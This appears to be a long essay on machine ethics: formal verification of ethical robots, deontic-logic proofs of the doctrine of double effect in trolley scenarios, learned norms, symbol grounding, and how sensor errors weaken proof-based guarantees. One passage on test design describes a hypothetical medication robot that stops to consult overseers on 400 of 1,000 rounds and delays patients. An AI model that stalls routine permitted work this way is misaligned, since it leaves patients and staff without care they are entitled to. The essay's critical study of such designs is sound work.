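To verify the engine, Dennis and colleagues rewrote it for their model checker and replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid. They couldn't prove that the humans would stay out of the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They did prove the weaker property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. In a probabilistic analysis of the same grid, the first human never fell into the hole, but the second fell in 71.9 percent of the time.

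They also checked the engine on its own with four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four bad outcomes, so there were 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. Whenever the engine selected an action that would put a human in the hole, all the other actions would have done so too. The engine therefore applied its priorities correctly in every case, yet in the grid one human usually fell in. This happened because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and it could not reach the second human in time from there. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it could not reject that move based on its later effects.

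Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, combined simulation with explicit rules on a humanoid NAO robot. If every task proposed by the robot's ordinary software would leave a human in danger, a planner adds others, such as walking into the human's path. A safety layer that can only veto actions could not do this. The decision module then ranks the tasks by Asimov's laws, putting human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety.

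Verification was harder than with the aircraft. With two possible tasks, each property took less than a minute to check. With three, Bremner and colleagues stopped the program after a week. They succeeded only after assuming that the comparisons are consistent, meaning that if one task is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Each property then took about three days. Without that assumption, the model checker found a case in which the module never selected a task. The third task raised the number of states from 1,192 to about 1.7 million, so checking a robot in advance can also become too slow.

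### Principles from logic and facts from learning

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use logic to provide the ethical principles and machine learning to help establish the facts. They credit Bringsjord's group as the first they know of to represent ethical principles explicitly in deontic logic.

They object to learning the principles as well, because no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts about what people do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and began making racist and misogynistic remarks. Choosing better examples doesn't remove the problem, because a designer needs an ethical principle to decide which examples are better. Professional ethicists can't simply supply the data either, because researchers have found biases in their judgments too.

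Kim and colleagues derive from each principle a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true if an action is to be ethical. Suppose the software of an ambulance uses the siren whenever this would shorten the trip, even if there is no emergency. A principle that goes back to Kant requires that one could still act on one's reasons if everyone who had the same reasons acted in the same way. In symbols:

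◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

C(x) means that a siren would get x's ambulance to its destination sooner, and A(x) means that x uses the siren. The arrow means that x regards C(x) as a reason for A(x). P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The formula requires that a can rationally believe that sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. If data indicate that drivers would start to ignore the sirens, the proposition is probably false and the plan unethical.

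This is an attractive division of labor, but it does not yet provide machine-checked proofs. Kim and colleagues borrow the notation of modal logic without giving rules of inference, so a proof checker could not verify their arguments. Their tests can also depend on what is possible when likelihood matters more. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking passes the test because the driver behind might avoid a crash, "even if this is improbable". Not braking fails because the driver in front cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape serious injury. But it is also possible, though improbable, that the pedestrian will jump clear.

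### Learning the norms as well

Other researchers also want machines to learn ethical norms. In *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg (2018) favors learning because people may have too many norms to program in advance, and because norms vary between cultures and over time. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) look for a general approach so that designers would not need a collection of ad hoc rules.

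*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) argues that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Abel and colleagues want AI systems to take people's desires, goals and preferences into account while still learning what these are.

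This approach is appealing because the robot decides whether to consult people with the same calculation it uses for every other decision, whereas the Rensselaer robot needs a separate rule. Suppose a robot is 70 percent sure that a patient wants a painkiller that causes drowsiness. Giving the drug is worth 10 if the patient wants it and −20 if not, and asking first subtracts 1. Giving the drug at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first, and giving the drug only if the patient wants it, has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so the robot asks. If it were more than 95 percent sure, it would give the drug without asking.

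The result depends on the numbers, however, and one way to get them is to learn from human conduct. The method in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) combines what an agent learns about its task with what humans do, assuming that most human behavior is ethical. Kim and colleagues' objection applies to that assumption, although they allow that learned norms can be acceptable if independent ethical principles support them.

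The learning-based approach has grown enough to have its own surveys, such as the systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024). Stenseke holds a related view, arguing in a thesis that people should develop moral machines "bottom-up", with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will operate.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu believe that learning alone cannot work, and in Nallur and colleagues they call it "mathematically impossible" to automate machine ethics that way. Besides the earlier point that ethics consists of declarative sentences, they argue that applying a principle requires facts about the present case that no data about the past contain. For example, judging whether a killing was premeditated requires knowing about this particular killer's history and state of mind.

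The argument supports only a weaker conclusion. People need a statement of what fairness is before they can justify calling a machine unfair, but it doesn't follow that the machine must contain such a statement to behave fairly. A nurse can treat patients fairly without being able to define fairness. The novelty of each case doesn't rule out learning either, since a trained program can take facts about a new case as input.

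### Where the camps agree and where they part

The joint paper is by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu, Dennis and the computer scientist Vivek Nallur, who favors combining several kinds of reasoning. The four agree that most current systems whose decisions have ethical effects should use formal ethical reasoning. They also agree that testing, consulting the people affected and monitoring systems in use are essential for now, because it is often hard to tell when a principle applies to a given situation. This is a considerable concession from Bringsjord, who in 2006 rejected testing as a basis for trust. But none of the four defends learning alone, so their agreement does not represent the whole field.

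Researchers differ on how much proof a robot needs. Dennis regards this as partly an engineering question. Some settings require rigorous ethical reasoning behind every decision, others need only a layer of transparent rules, and a few may need only a system that has learned its ethics. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu look forward to a time when only formally verified systems are allowed to take actions with a serious ethical impact.

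A deeper disagreement is about conflicts between principles. The first step of the Rensselaer method is to choose an ethical theory, but Nallur objects that more than one principle may apply to any real problem. In Nallur's example, a robot carries a camera so that relatives and caregivers can be "present" with an elderly person, and a caregiver may need to check on that person in the bedroom, where they expect privacy. Nallur would have the robot follow the principle that the people immediately affected prefer in such a case, and would sometimes let it break a rule for someone's benefit.

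Bringsjord and Govindarajulu admit that the main ethical theories contradict one another, and say they have no developed solution. Dennis doubts that preferences can settle the matter either. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system. They call for a more systematic account of the properties an ethical machine should have, without which engineers don't know what to verify.

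The four authors also disagree about a theorem. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hold that artificial moral agents already exist, which they derive from definitions of "agent", "moral agent" and "free will". Nallur and Dennis accept that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but doubt that these capture what people usually mean by a moral agent. Critics of robots that act on proofs from an ethical code likewise object to the starting point rather than the proof.

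## What the hand-built demonstrations showed

The Rensselaer group has demonstrated its method on small, hand-built scenarios involving runaway trolleys, a prisoner of war, a medical kit and a handful of pills. The most detailed is the simulation of the doctrine of double effect that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published in 2017. They released its axioms and code, so it is the best place to see how much the computer derived and how much people supplied.

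### The doctrine of double effect in symbols

The doctrine concerns actions that do both good and harm. In its simple version, it allows such an action if the agent doesn't intend the harm, the harm is a side effect rather than the means to the good, and the good significantly outweighs the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose it partly because experiments had found that ordinary people's judgments follow it, whatever their ethical views.

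To make the doctrine testable, they treat effects as fluents, the changeable states of the world in the event calculus. An action α starts some fluents, which form the set α_I, and ends others, which form the set α_T. A function μ gives each fluent a value at each moment, positive for good fluents (g) and negative for bad ones (b). Γ stands for the background axioms, σ for the situation, H for the last moment that counts, and γ for the margin by which the good must exceed the harm. Agent a may perform α at time t if all of these conditions hold:

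- F1: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). The action is not forbidden, in the sense that nobody can derive from Γ a duty not to perform it.
- F2: Γ ⊢ Σ_y (Σ_{f∈α_I} μ(f, y) − Σ_{f∈α_T} μ(f, y)) > γ, where y runs from t + 1 to H. The values of what the action starts, minus the values of what it ends, add up to more than γ.
- F3a: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some g in α_I, or Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬Holds(b, y)) for some b in α_T. The agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 must still hold without the other good effects.
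- F3b: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every b in α_I, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(g, y)) for every g in α_T. The agent intends no bad effect.
- F4: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)), plus three parallel formulas for effects that consist in something not holding. The symbol ▷ means "is a means to", so no harm may be a means to a good.

(The printed version of F1 has a second ¬, in front of the O. Taken literally, it would reject every action that people can prove to be permitted. The explanation printed beside it shows that this is a slip.)

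F1 requires only that there be no proof that the action is prohibited, whereas the 2006 proposal requires a proof that it is permissible. In the intensive-care example, code O has no rule about R1, so ending H1's life support would pass F1 under that code. F4 would still reject it because the death is a means, but where harm is only a side effect, a gap in the code makes the action easier to permit.

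A fifth condition, F5, requires that if there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also say more simply that the action must be unavoidable. They consider F5 important to the doctrine but left it out because it requires reasoning about what would happen if things were otherwise, which is hard to compute. F1 to F4 examine one action at a time, so even if the agent could stop a trolley with a brake and hurt nobody, diverting it toward a bystander could still pass every condition the program checks.

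### Two tracks and three people

In the simulation, a trolley rolls along track 1 toward two people who cannot move out of the way, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. It advances one position per moment. In the first scenario, the agent can throw a switch at position 3 that sends the trolley to the start of track 2, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second scenario there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, where the collision will kill P3 and stop the trolley.

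Each person's death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and the margin γ is 0.5. For a single moment in both scenarios, F2 subtracts the combined value of P1's and P2's deaths (−2) from the value of P3's death (−1). The result is +1, which exceeds 0.5.

This sum is correct only if the deaths the agent prevents count as fluents that the action ends. Strictly speaking, an action can't end P1's death while P1 is still alive. If the program left out the prevented deaths, the total would be −1 and the program would reject both actions.

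The margin is also a weaker constraint than the informal doctrine suggests. Since deaths come in whole numbers, a margin of 0.5 for one moment requires only that the action save at least one more life than it takes. F2 also adds up the values over every moment until H, so a surplus of one life counts as 10 over ten moments. A longer horizon therefore makes any fixed margin easier to exceed.

The two scenarios differ only in F4. To decide whether P3's death is a means, the program removes the formulas that mention P3 and checks whether P1 and P2 still survive. In the switch case they do, since the trolley still leaves track 1. In the push case nothing stops the trolley, so P3's death counts as a means. (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves call this definition "far from perfect".)

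| Condition | Switch | Push | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | holds | holds | The axioms yield no prohibition |
| F2 | holds | holds | The values and the margin |
| F3a | holds | holds | A duty to save P1 and P2 |
| F3b | holds | holds | The axioms yield no intention to harm P3 |
| F4 | holds | fails | Whether the rescue depends on P3 |

The program therefore allows the agent to throw the switch but not to push P3, which agrees with the doctrine.

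### How much of the verdict was in the input

People supplied the program with 39 formulas for the switch case and 38 for the push case. By hand, they specified:

- where the trolley and the three people are, and how the trolley moves
- what each action does
- the value of a death, and the margin
- that the agent knows it is in this situation
- that the agent ought to save both P1 and P2, and believes that it ought to

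The verdict depends on the last item. DCEC's rule for turning duties into intentions uses it to derive the agent's intention to save P1 and P2, which satisfies F3a. Without the duty, the other axioms would not give the agent this intention, and the program would not let it throw the switch.

The result depends even on how the duty is worded. If the agent had a duty to save only P1, then P2's survival would be one of the "other good effects" that F3a sets aside. That would leave one life saved and one lost, for a total of 0, and the switch would fail the conditions as written. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that ideally the agent would derive its duty from more basic premises.

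Still, the program derives from general conditions and the layout of the tracks that throwing the switch is allowed and pushing P3 is not. No formula contains either result. If someone moved P3 off track 2, the program could work out the new result without a new ethical rule.

The ethical codes in the intensive-care example come much closer to stating their verdicts outright. The duties in O* specify exactly the pair of actions that another formula marks as best, so the prover only has to combine the two. If the hospital had a third patient, someone would have to write another duty. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that they had simplified the example, since a real code would classify every basic action available to a hospital robot.

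Other researchers have repeated the exercise with different tools. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) translates the hospital codes into standard deontic logic and, "for sake of simplicity", gives each robot one specific action. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) uses a prover called Hyper to show that an ethical code guarantees a desired outcome. These results are evidence that such proofs don't depend on one group's software, but the scenarios are no larger, so they don't show that the method would work on a ward.

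### Prisoners, medical kits and stolen guns

In the group's other ethical demonstrations, too, people describe a situation in formulas and a prover looks for a conflict or a verdict. One concerns *akrasia*, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's better judgment. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) describes this demonstration, in which a robot guarding a prisoner of war must choose whether to answer an attack with violence. The robot has separate modules for self-defense and for looking after detainees, so its architecture needs a way to predict that the two will conflict.

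According to the RAIR Lab, the robot must be able to recognize an akratic action and conclude that if it had hurt the prisoner, it would have committed one. F5 requires this kind of reasoning about what would have happened if things were otherwise. The lab had therefore demonstrated it for one act before Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put off the general case in 2017. To use this reasoning on a battlefield, a robot would have to detect who was attacking it and whether that person was a prisoner.

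In another RAIR Lab demonstration, a simulated robot has a duty to give health packs to injured soldiers, but it has only one pack for two soldiers. The robot recognizes the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If it finds none, it chooses anyway. The lab presents this as an answer to Alan Winfield's rescue robot, which sometimes hesitated between two humans and saved neither. This approach also improves on the 2006 rule of stopping to consult people, since both soldiers could die during the consultation.

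The scenario took place in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulator that the lab built. Outside the simulator, the robot would also need to judge how badly each soldier was hurt and whether half a pack would be enough.

A third example is about a care robot that ends up selling drugs. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, a new "deep-empathy" module gives the robot a duty to take care of a poor patient's needs. The patient needs money, and the robot's knowledge includes these formulas:

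1. (take-care-of-needs ∧ needs-money) → give-money
2. give-money → have-money
3. have-money → (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity)
4. ¬other-legal-activity
5. sell-drug → illegal-act

If the robot takes care of the patient's needs, lines 1 to 4 imply that it sells drugs, and line 5 makes this an illegal act, which the designers have forbidden. Each module passes an ethical check on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the prover SNARK is run on all of them together.

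This is a good argument for checking modules together, because the designers of the empathy module could easily miss a conflict with someone else's rule. But the prover found the danger only because line 3 listed selling drugs as a way to get money. Someone who had not thought of that would have written a different line 3, and the check would have found nothing wrong.

The AI in the gun-locking simulations of Bringsjord and colleagues needs even more knowledge, and no gun has a sensor that supplies it. Before the AI can forbid a shot, it must prove that the attacker knows what the victim wants, knows that the victim intends to do something that will achieve it, and knows that the shot will prevent this.

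Their rules are also circular. They forbid preventing people from achieving their goals unless the doctrine of double effect overrides the ban, but the doctrine's first condition is that the action is not forbidden. If the other conditions hold, one can consistently conclude either that the shot is forbidden or that it is allowed. The result then depends on which question the program answers first.

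The group has also worked on other ethical theories. Its papers, as listed by Govindarajulu and colleagues, include a 2018 formalization of virtue ethics (which is concerned with character more than with single acts), a 2019 paper on engineering virtuous machines, and a formal model of self-sacrifice. These widen the range of principles that the logic can express, but that alone does not show that a robot can apply one of them in an ordinary room.

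### Robots and rooms with real sensors

Some of the group's demonstrations do use real sensors. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, 2015), three small humanoid Nao robots take a test devised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Each robot receives one of five pills, three of which are harmless and two of which make a robot unable to speak. Two of the robots get the silencing pills and the third gets a harmless one, but none of them knows which kind it received. A human then asks each robot which kind it got.

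In the physical version, a tap on a sensor on the robot's head represented swallowing a pill, and the experimenters secretly muted two of the three robots. When the human asked the question, each robot tried to prove that it hadn't received a silencing pill. All three failed and tried to say "I don't know", but only the unmuted one made a sound. It heard itself, added this fact to its knowledge, and tried again. A robot that has swallowed a silencing pill cannot speak, so this time the proof succeeded.

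The robot had to detect a tap, a spoken question and its own voice, and turn what it heard into a formula it could reason from. The trolley simulation leaves out this step, as does the PAGI World version of the test. The prover in that version did not use DCEC's perception operator, so the program gave the robot a formula stating that it had said "I don't know".

The pill test, however, involves no duty or prohibition. Bringsjord and colleagues regard self-consciousness as a requirement for moral competence, and they built the robots to pass a test of the logical structure of self-consciousness, though Bringsjord does not believe that the robots are self-conscious. The experiment shows that a robot can use a sound as a premise in a proof, but not that it can recognize when someone has a right or is in danger.

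*Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) describes the demonstration with the richest set of sensors, a meeting room with microphones and Kinect motion sensors. Software transcribes what people say, listens for a trigger word, and extracts the speaker's intent. The system uses DCEC to track what each person knows and believes, so that it can alert someone who missed part of a discussion and is acting on outdated information. Because the software can mishear names, a separate service suggests likely matches. But according to a footnote, the work does not use the deontic part of DCEC.

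The group's demonstrations therefore tend to include either ethical reasoning or real sensors, but not both. A bedside robot would need a single proof that covers both. In the 2021 military case, Bringsjord and colleagues bring the two closer together by having other agents sense the scene and report to the artificial adjudicator. This moves the sensing to different machines but doesn't remove the need for it.

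### How the rest of the field tests its machines

Small, hand-built scenarios are common throughout machine ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 papers that describe 48 ethical machines. Researchers evaluated over half of these machines only informally, for example with a few sample scenarios, or not at all. They evaluated the rest with tests or formal proofs, in about equal numbers. Only 27 percent of the machines processed their input automatically, and a person had to prepare it for the others. About a quarter of the machines involved a robot, and some of those robots were simulated.

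The double-effect paper compares fairly well with the others. Tolmeijer and colleagues count it among the systems with a formal proof and among the few with published code. But they also explain that such a proof assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists, and that researchers must still find out whether the system behaves as expected in different cases. The trolley simulation has been evaluated by formal proof, in two cases and with one set of values.

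The rival methods have had trouble with small models too. When Dennis and colleagues analyzed Winfield's rescue robot on a five-by-five grid, their probabilities of rescue differed greatly from those in the experiments with physical robots. Dennis and Slavkovik attribute this largely to differences between the grid and the robots' arena, a table with a hole in it. This is direct evidence that a correct analysis of a small model can be a poor guide to a real robot, even in a simple setting.

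Researchers also had no common standard for comparing the systems. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks, few data sets, and no consensus on what the correct output was. Four years later, Stenseke (2024) reported in *On the computational complexity of ethics* that machine ethics still had no benchmarks, either general or for particular domains. Researchers tested each system only under the conditions of its own experiment, and Stenseke argues that this severely limits what they can conclude about larger problems or other settings. For example, the trolley program and Winfield's robot both deal with rescuing people, but the published results don't show how well either would handle the other's problem.

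### The case for small scenarios

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have a good reply to part of this criticism. They took their two scenarios from experiments in which Hauser and colleagues asked people to judge trolley problems. Psychologists use such problems to isolate a principle. The switch and push cases save and lose the same number of people, so a difference in judgment must have another source. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also defend the duty they supplied by hand, since the experimenters explicitly asked their human subjects to save the people on the track.

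The reply succeeds if the aim is to show that the formulas capture the doctrine. A crowded hospital scenario would be worse for this purpose, because if the program gave a strange answer, it would be hard to tell which of a thousand formulas was responsible. The two cases in the trolley simulation differ in only one condition, and that condition gives the intended result in both.

But the simulation is a rather limited test of agreement with human judgment. Hauser and colleagues used 19 trolley problems, and the simulation includes two of them. In a third, people generally approve of throwing a switch even though the harm is a means to the rescue, which the simple doctrine forbids. Philosophers have proposed a "doctrine of triple effect" for such cases, which allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their formal version also covers this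 doctrine, but the switch and push cases don't test that claim. Adding the third problem would have made the simulation a more demanding test.

Human judgments may also be the wrong standard for a robot. In an experiment by Malle and colleagues, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite, people judged the same dilemma differently when the central figure was a robot rather than a human. If that holds in general, people may object to what a robot does even when it follows the rules they apply to one another.

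The comparison with human subjects fails completely for perception. A person who reads that someone is standing on the track already knows what people, tracks and trolleys are, so an experimenter can take that understanding for granted. The program has only the information in its 39 formulas, so a robot's engineers must provide the understanding.

A second defense is that some jobs are small. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, argue that symbolic methods work best in limited domains where designers can predict the decisions that will arise. A machine that only dispenses prescribed pills might fit this description. A short list of formulas could describe nearly all of its job, and the word "toy" would be unfair. But Charisi and colleagues add that any real system must also connect its symbols to sensors and motors. Bringsjord, moreover, has wanted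 robots that can handle much more than dispensing pills. In an undated article from Rensselaer, he says that no finite set of rules made in advance can anticipate every scenario in war, and that robots therefore need deeper reasoning on board. If so, success in scenarios that the designers anticipated is weak evidence that a robot can reason this way.

### The forecasts of 2006

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues expected hospitals to use robots for surgery, tests and medication "sooner rather than later". They set their intensive-care example in 2020, when teams of robots and software agents would deliver much of the health care. They also predicted that libraries for computational ethics would become as routine as the code libraries that come with programming languages.

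The date was too early, since in 2020 nurses still gave the injections and surgeons controlled the robots that helped them operate. But an example's setting is not a firm forecast, and the group does not seem to have kept to it. The drug-selling story of 2015 is set in 2084, and in it robots become the mainstay of health care only after a financial collapse in the 2040s.

The prediction about libraries is a better test because it concerns the group's own field and did not depend on progress in robot hardware. It had not come true by 2020 either. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that researchers in machine ethics rarely published their code and worked in separate clusters with little contact between them. The Rensselaer group did more than most to make its prediction come true by releasing ShadowProver and a parser that turns a restricted form of English into DCEC formulas. But for a library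 to become routine, engineers outside the group must also use it.

### What would count as a realistic test

The Rensselaer article describes a plan much closer to a realistic test than the trolley simulation. Robots would face dilemmas in experiments with people, make decisions, and explain those decisions in ways that people accept. In the article's example, a robot medic carrying urgently needed medication to a field hospital comes across a Marine with a broken thighbone. The robot must decide whether to stop. If it stops, it must work out that the Marine could bleed to death without traction, and then decide whether it may cause the intense pain of traction.

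The last decision is a typical case for the doctrine of double effect, since the pain is a side effect of saving the Marine's life. A prover could probably handle it easily given the right formulas. It is harder to get from a camera image of a man on the ground to the formula that he is bleeding internally. A test that supplied this formula by hand would leave out most of the medic's job.

It also matters who chooses the cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend that experts in a domain collect typical cases and the answers they agree on. They point out that extreme dilemmas are rare in everyday life and that people largely agree about ordinary cases. For a hospital robot, this would mean fewer trolley problems and more medication rounds, including rounds where a wristband has been swapped, a patient refuses a drug, or a doctor has just changed a prescription. The engineers should not see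 these cases before they finish the robot's code. Otherwise they could write the formulas that each case needs, as happened in the drug-selling example.

A fair test would have to record missed duties and the length of each delay as well as forbidden actions. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 medication rounds and never gives a wrong drug, but stops to consult its overseers on 400 of them. It has kept to the 2006 rule, yet 400 patients have had to wait, and the nurses would soon go back to doing the rounds themselves. The test would also give the same cases to a second robot with the same sensors but a simple checklist in place of the prover, because only that comparison can show how much the proofs contribute.

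## Turning sensor readings into true or false predicates

Before a robot can prove that it may give a drug to the person in bed 4, it needs formulas about that person, the syringe and the prescription. Its cameras and scanners produce only numbers, which software must turn into predicates such as Patient(x). Researchers call the connection between symbols and things grounding, and critics regard it as a weak point of the logicist approach. The term covers two problems, meaning and accuracy, and a safety guarantee depends almost entirely on accuracy.

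### Meaning and accuracy

The problem of meaning is how a symbol can mean something to the machine itself, not only to the people who read it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compared a symbol-processing program to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. The axiom Patient(x) → Human(x) is like such an entry because it connects one string of characters to another.

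The standard reply was that engineers need only attach the symbol system to the world through sensors. Harnad thought this trivialized the task of picking out what symbols refer to. He proposed a hybrid system that would use internal copies of its sensory input to compare how similar two horses look. To identify one as a horse, it would also need to detect the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules and anything else a viewer might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features, and the names of the learned categories would be the elementary symbols from which the system builds all the others.

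In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a strict test for such proposals, the zero semantical commitment condition. The machine may have sensors, algorithms and computing power, but nobody may build meanings into it beforehand or supply them from outside. Taddeo and Floridi concluded that all eight proposals they examined fail. Harnad's fails because a network that learns from labeled examples depends on people who already know what a horse is. A network that learns without labels still has built-in biases, and people must check whether the groups it finds make sense.

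Taddeo and Floridi then proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), which derives a symbol's first meaning from the internal states that accompany the machine's actions. Müller argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015) that no solution, including theirs, can satisfy their condition. A machine can use a symbol rightly or wrongly only if something counts as success for it, so it needs a goal. If designers supply the goal, they break the condition, but without one the machine merely reacts to its surroundings, as a sunflower turns toward the sun.

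Bringsjord (2015), *The symbol grounding problem ... remains unsolved*, appears just before Müller's article in the same journal issue. Bringsjord is the leading advocate of robots that reason in symbols, but his case for their safety has never depended on their understanding anything, so the conclusion in his title damages his position less than it might seem to. In their 2021 paper on conflicting reports, Bringsjord and colleagues mention his view that AI can't really understand language as people do, and argue that logic can still support engineering that benefits people.

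The problem of accuracy is how often the software makes Patient(x) true when x is a patient and false when x is not. A barcode scanner that does not understand what a patient is might still read 9,999 wristbands out of 10,000 correctly, while a tired nurse who does understand can misread the name. A patient is safer with whichever makes fewer mistakes. Taddeo and Floridi accept that a strategy can fail their condition and still work when engineers build it. Müller separates the "hard" problem of how physics gives rise to meaning from the "easy" problem of how to reproduce in a machine the abilities that meaning gives us, and he considers only the easy one urgent.

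One could object that understanding improves accuracy, since someone who grasps what an injury is will recognize a kind they have never seen, while a program trained on examples may not. This is a serious worry, but testers can check it by counting the program's errors on unfamiliar cases. If two programs made equally few errors on every kind of case, it would make no difference to the patients that only one understood what it was doing.

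The AI Alignment Forum post *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* also treats grounding as a practical problem of learning. It describes grounding as a map from features of the world to an agent's own terms. A reader who knows the map can learn about the world from an encyclopedia the agent writes in those terms. A robot's axioms resemble such an encyclopedia. Suppose the engineers who wrote them used Patient for people admitted to the ward, but the camera software applies it to anyone lying in a bed. The software will then label a visitor who falls asleep on an empty bed as a patient. The robot may draw a wrong conclusion from that label even though every axiom is correct in the sense the engineers intended.

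### What rests on the word "injurious"

In a 2006 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues gave a formula for Asimov's First Law that obliges a robot to prevent any state of affairs p for which Injurious(p, y) is true of some human y. Software can detect robots and humans fairly well. The rest of the law depends on Injurious(p, y), but the paper neither defines this predicate nor gives a method for detecting when it holds.

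A surgeon's incision is an injury in the ordinary sense. If the software marks it as one, the robot ought to prevent the operation. Engineers can avoid this by reading "injurious" as "harmful on balance", but then whoever sets the predicate must first weigh the wound against the benefit of the surgery. Much of the ethical reasoning would then happen in the classifier, where no proof checker can examine it. It is also unclear whether ten minutes or an hour of extreme pain without medication counts as an injury.

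If the software marks something harmless as injurious, the robot acquires a duty to prevent it, but if the software misses a real injury, the formula gives the robot no duty. The 2006 method is meant to protect against such gaps by requiring a proof that an action is permissible. Under the First Law, though, the proof would have to show that the action injures nobody, and a list of the people the camera has detected doesn't imply that there are no others. Logic programming commonly handles this by treating anything not on record as false. The proof then succeeds because the software treats anyone the camera has missed as absent.

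Even a seemingly good error rate can be hard to live with. Suppose a robot considers 10,000 actions, 100 of which would injure someone, and its software classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly:

| | Marked injurious | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Would injure someone | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 |

Half of the alarms are false, so a robot that consulted its overseers at every alarm would interrupt them 198 times to prevent 99 injuries. One injurious action would still go undetected. The designers could require stronger evidence before the software marks an action as injurious, which would reduce false alarms but allow more injuries. The prover receives only a true-or-false predicate, which doesn't show how much evidence the designers required. If the cutoff is 0.5, a classifier's scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "true".

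### How errors add up in a proof

A proof usually needs several premises about the world. Suppose it uses ten, and each is 99 percent likely to be true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten premises are true is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

In about one case in ten, therefore, at least one premise is false.

Errors are rarely independent. Dim light, for example, can spoil all the robot's camera readings. Even so, the chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The probability that all ten premises are true is therefore at least 90 percent, and it reaches its maximum of 99 percent if the errors always happen together.

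In general, if the premises of a valid proof are false with probabilities ε₁ to εₙ, then

P(conclusion is true) ≥ P(all premises are true) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + … + εₙ)

The first inequality holds because the conclusion of a valid proof is true whenever all its premises are. The conclusion can also be true by luck when a premise is false. For example, if the robot mistakes one patient for another who needs the same drug, it may still do the right thing.

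This is what remains of the guarantee once the sensors can be wrong, and it is worth having. An argument with an invalid step offers no such bound, because its conclusion can be false even if every premise is true. But the bound weakens quickly as uncertain premises accumulate:

| Premises, each 99% reliable | Chance that all are true, if errors are independent | Least possible chance, with no such assumption |
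|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% |

A robot that makes 500 decisions a day, each from ten such premises, could on average base up to 50 of them on proofs that contain a false premise. Many of those mistakes would do no harm. To get the proportion of such decisions below one in a thousand without assuming that the errors are independent, engineers would need premises that are each wrong less than once in 10,000 times. A wristband scanner might be that accurate, but a judgment about what is injurious probably would not.

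The bound also suggests a better way to choose a proof. A prover ordinarily stops at the first proof it finds, however many uncertain premises that proof uses. If engineers gave it the premises' error rates, it could look for the proof with the smallest total error rate. Engineers can also check a premise with a second sensor. If each sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only once in 10,000 cases. If they share a defect, both may be wrong as often as once in 100. Correlated errors therefore make a second sensor less useful, although they also make it more likely that every premise in a long list is correct.

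### Putting doubt into the logic

The version of the calculus DCEC that the Rensselaer group used in 2017 could not represent error rates, and its rules treated every perception as true. If sensor software wrongly records that the robot perceives a patient in bed 4, the prover can derive that a patient is there. If two sensors give conflicting readings and the software records both as perceptions, the prover can derive a contradiction and then prove any statement.

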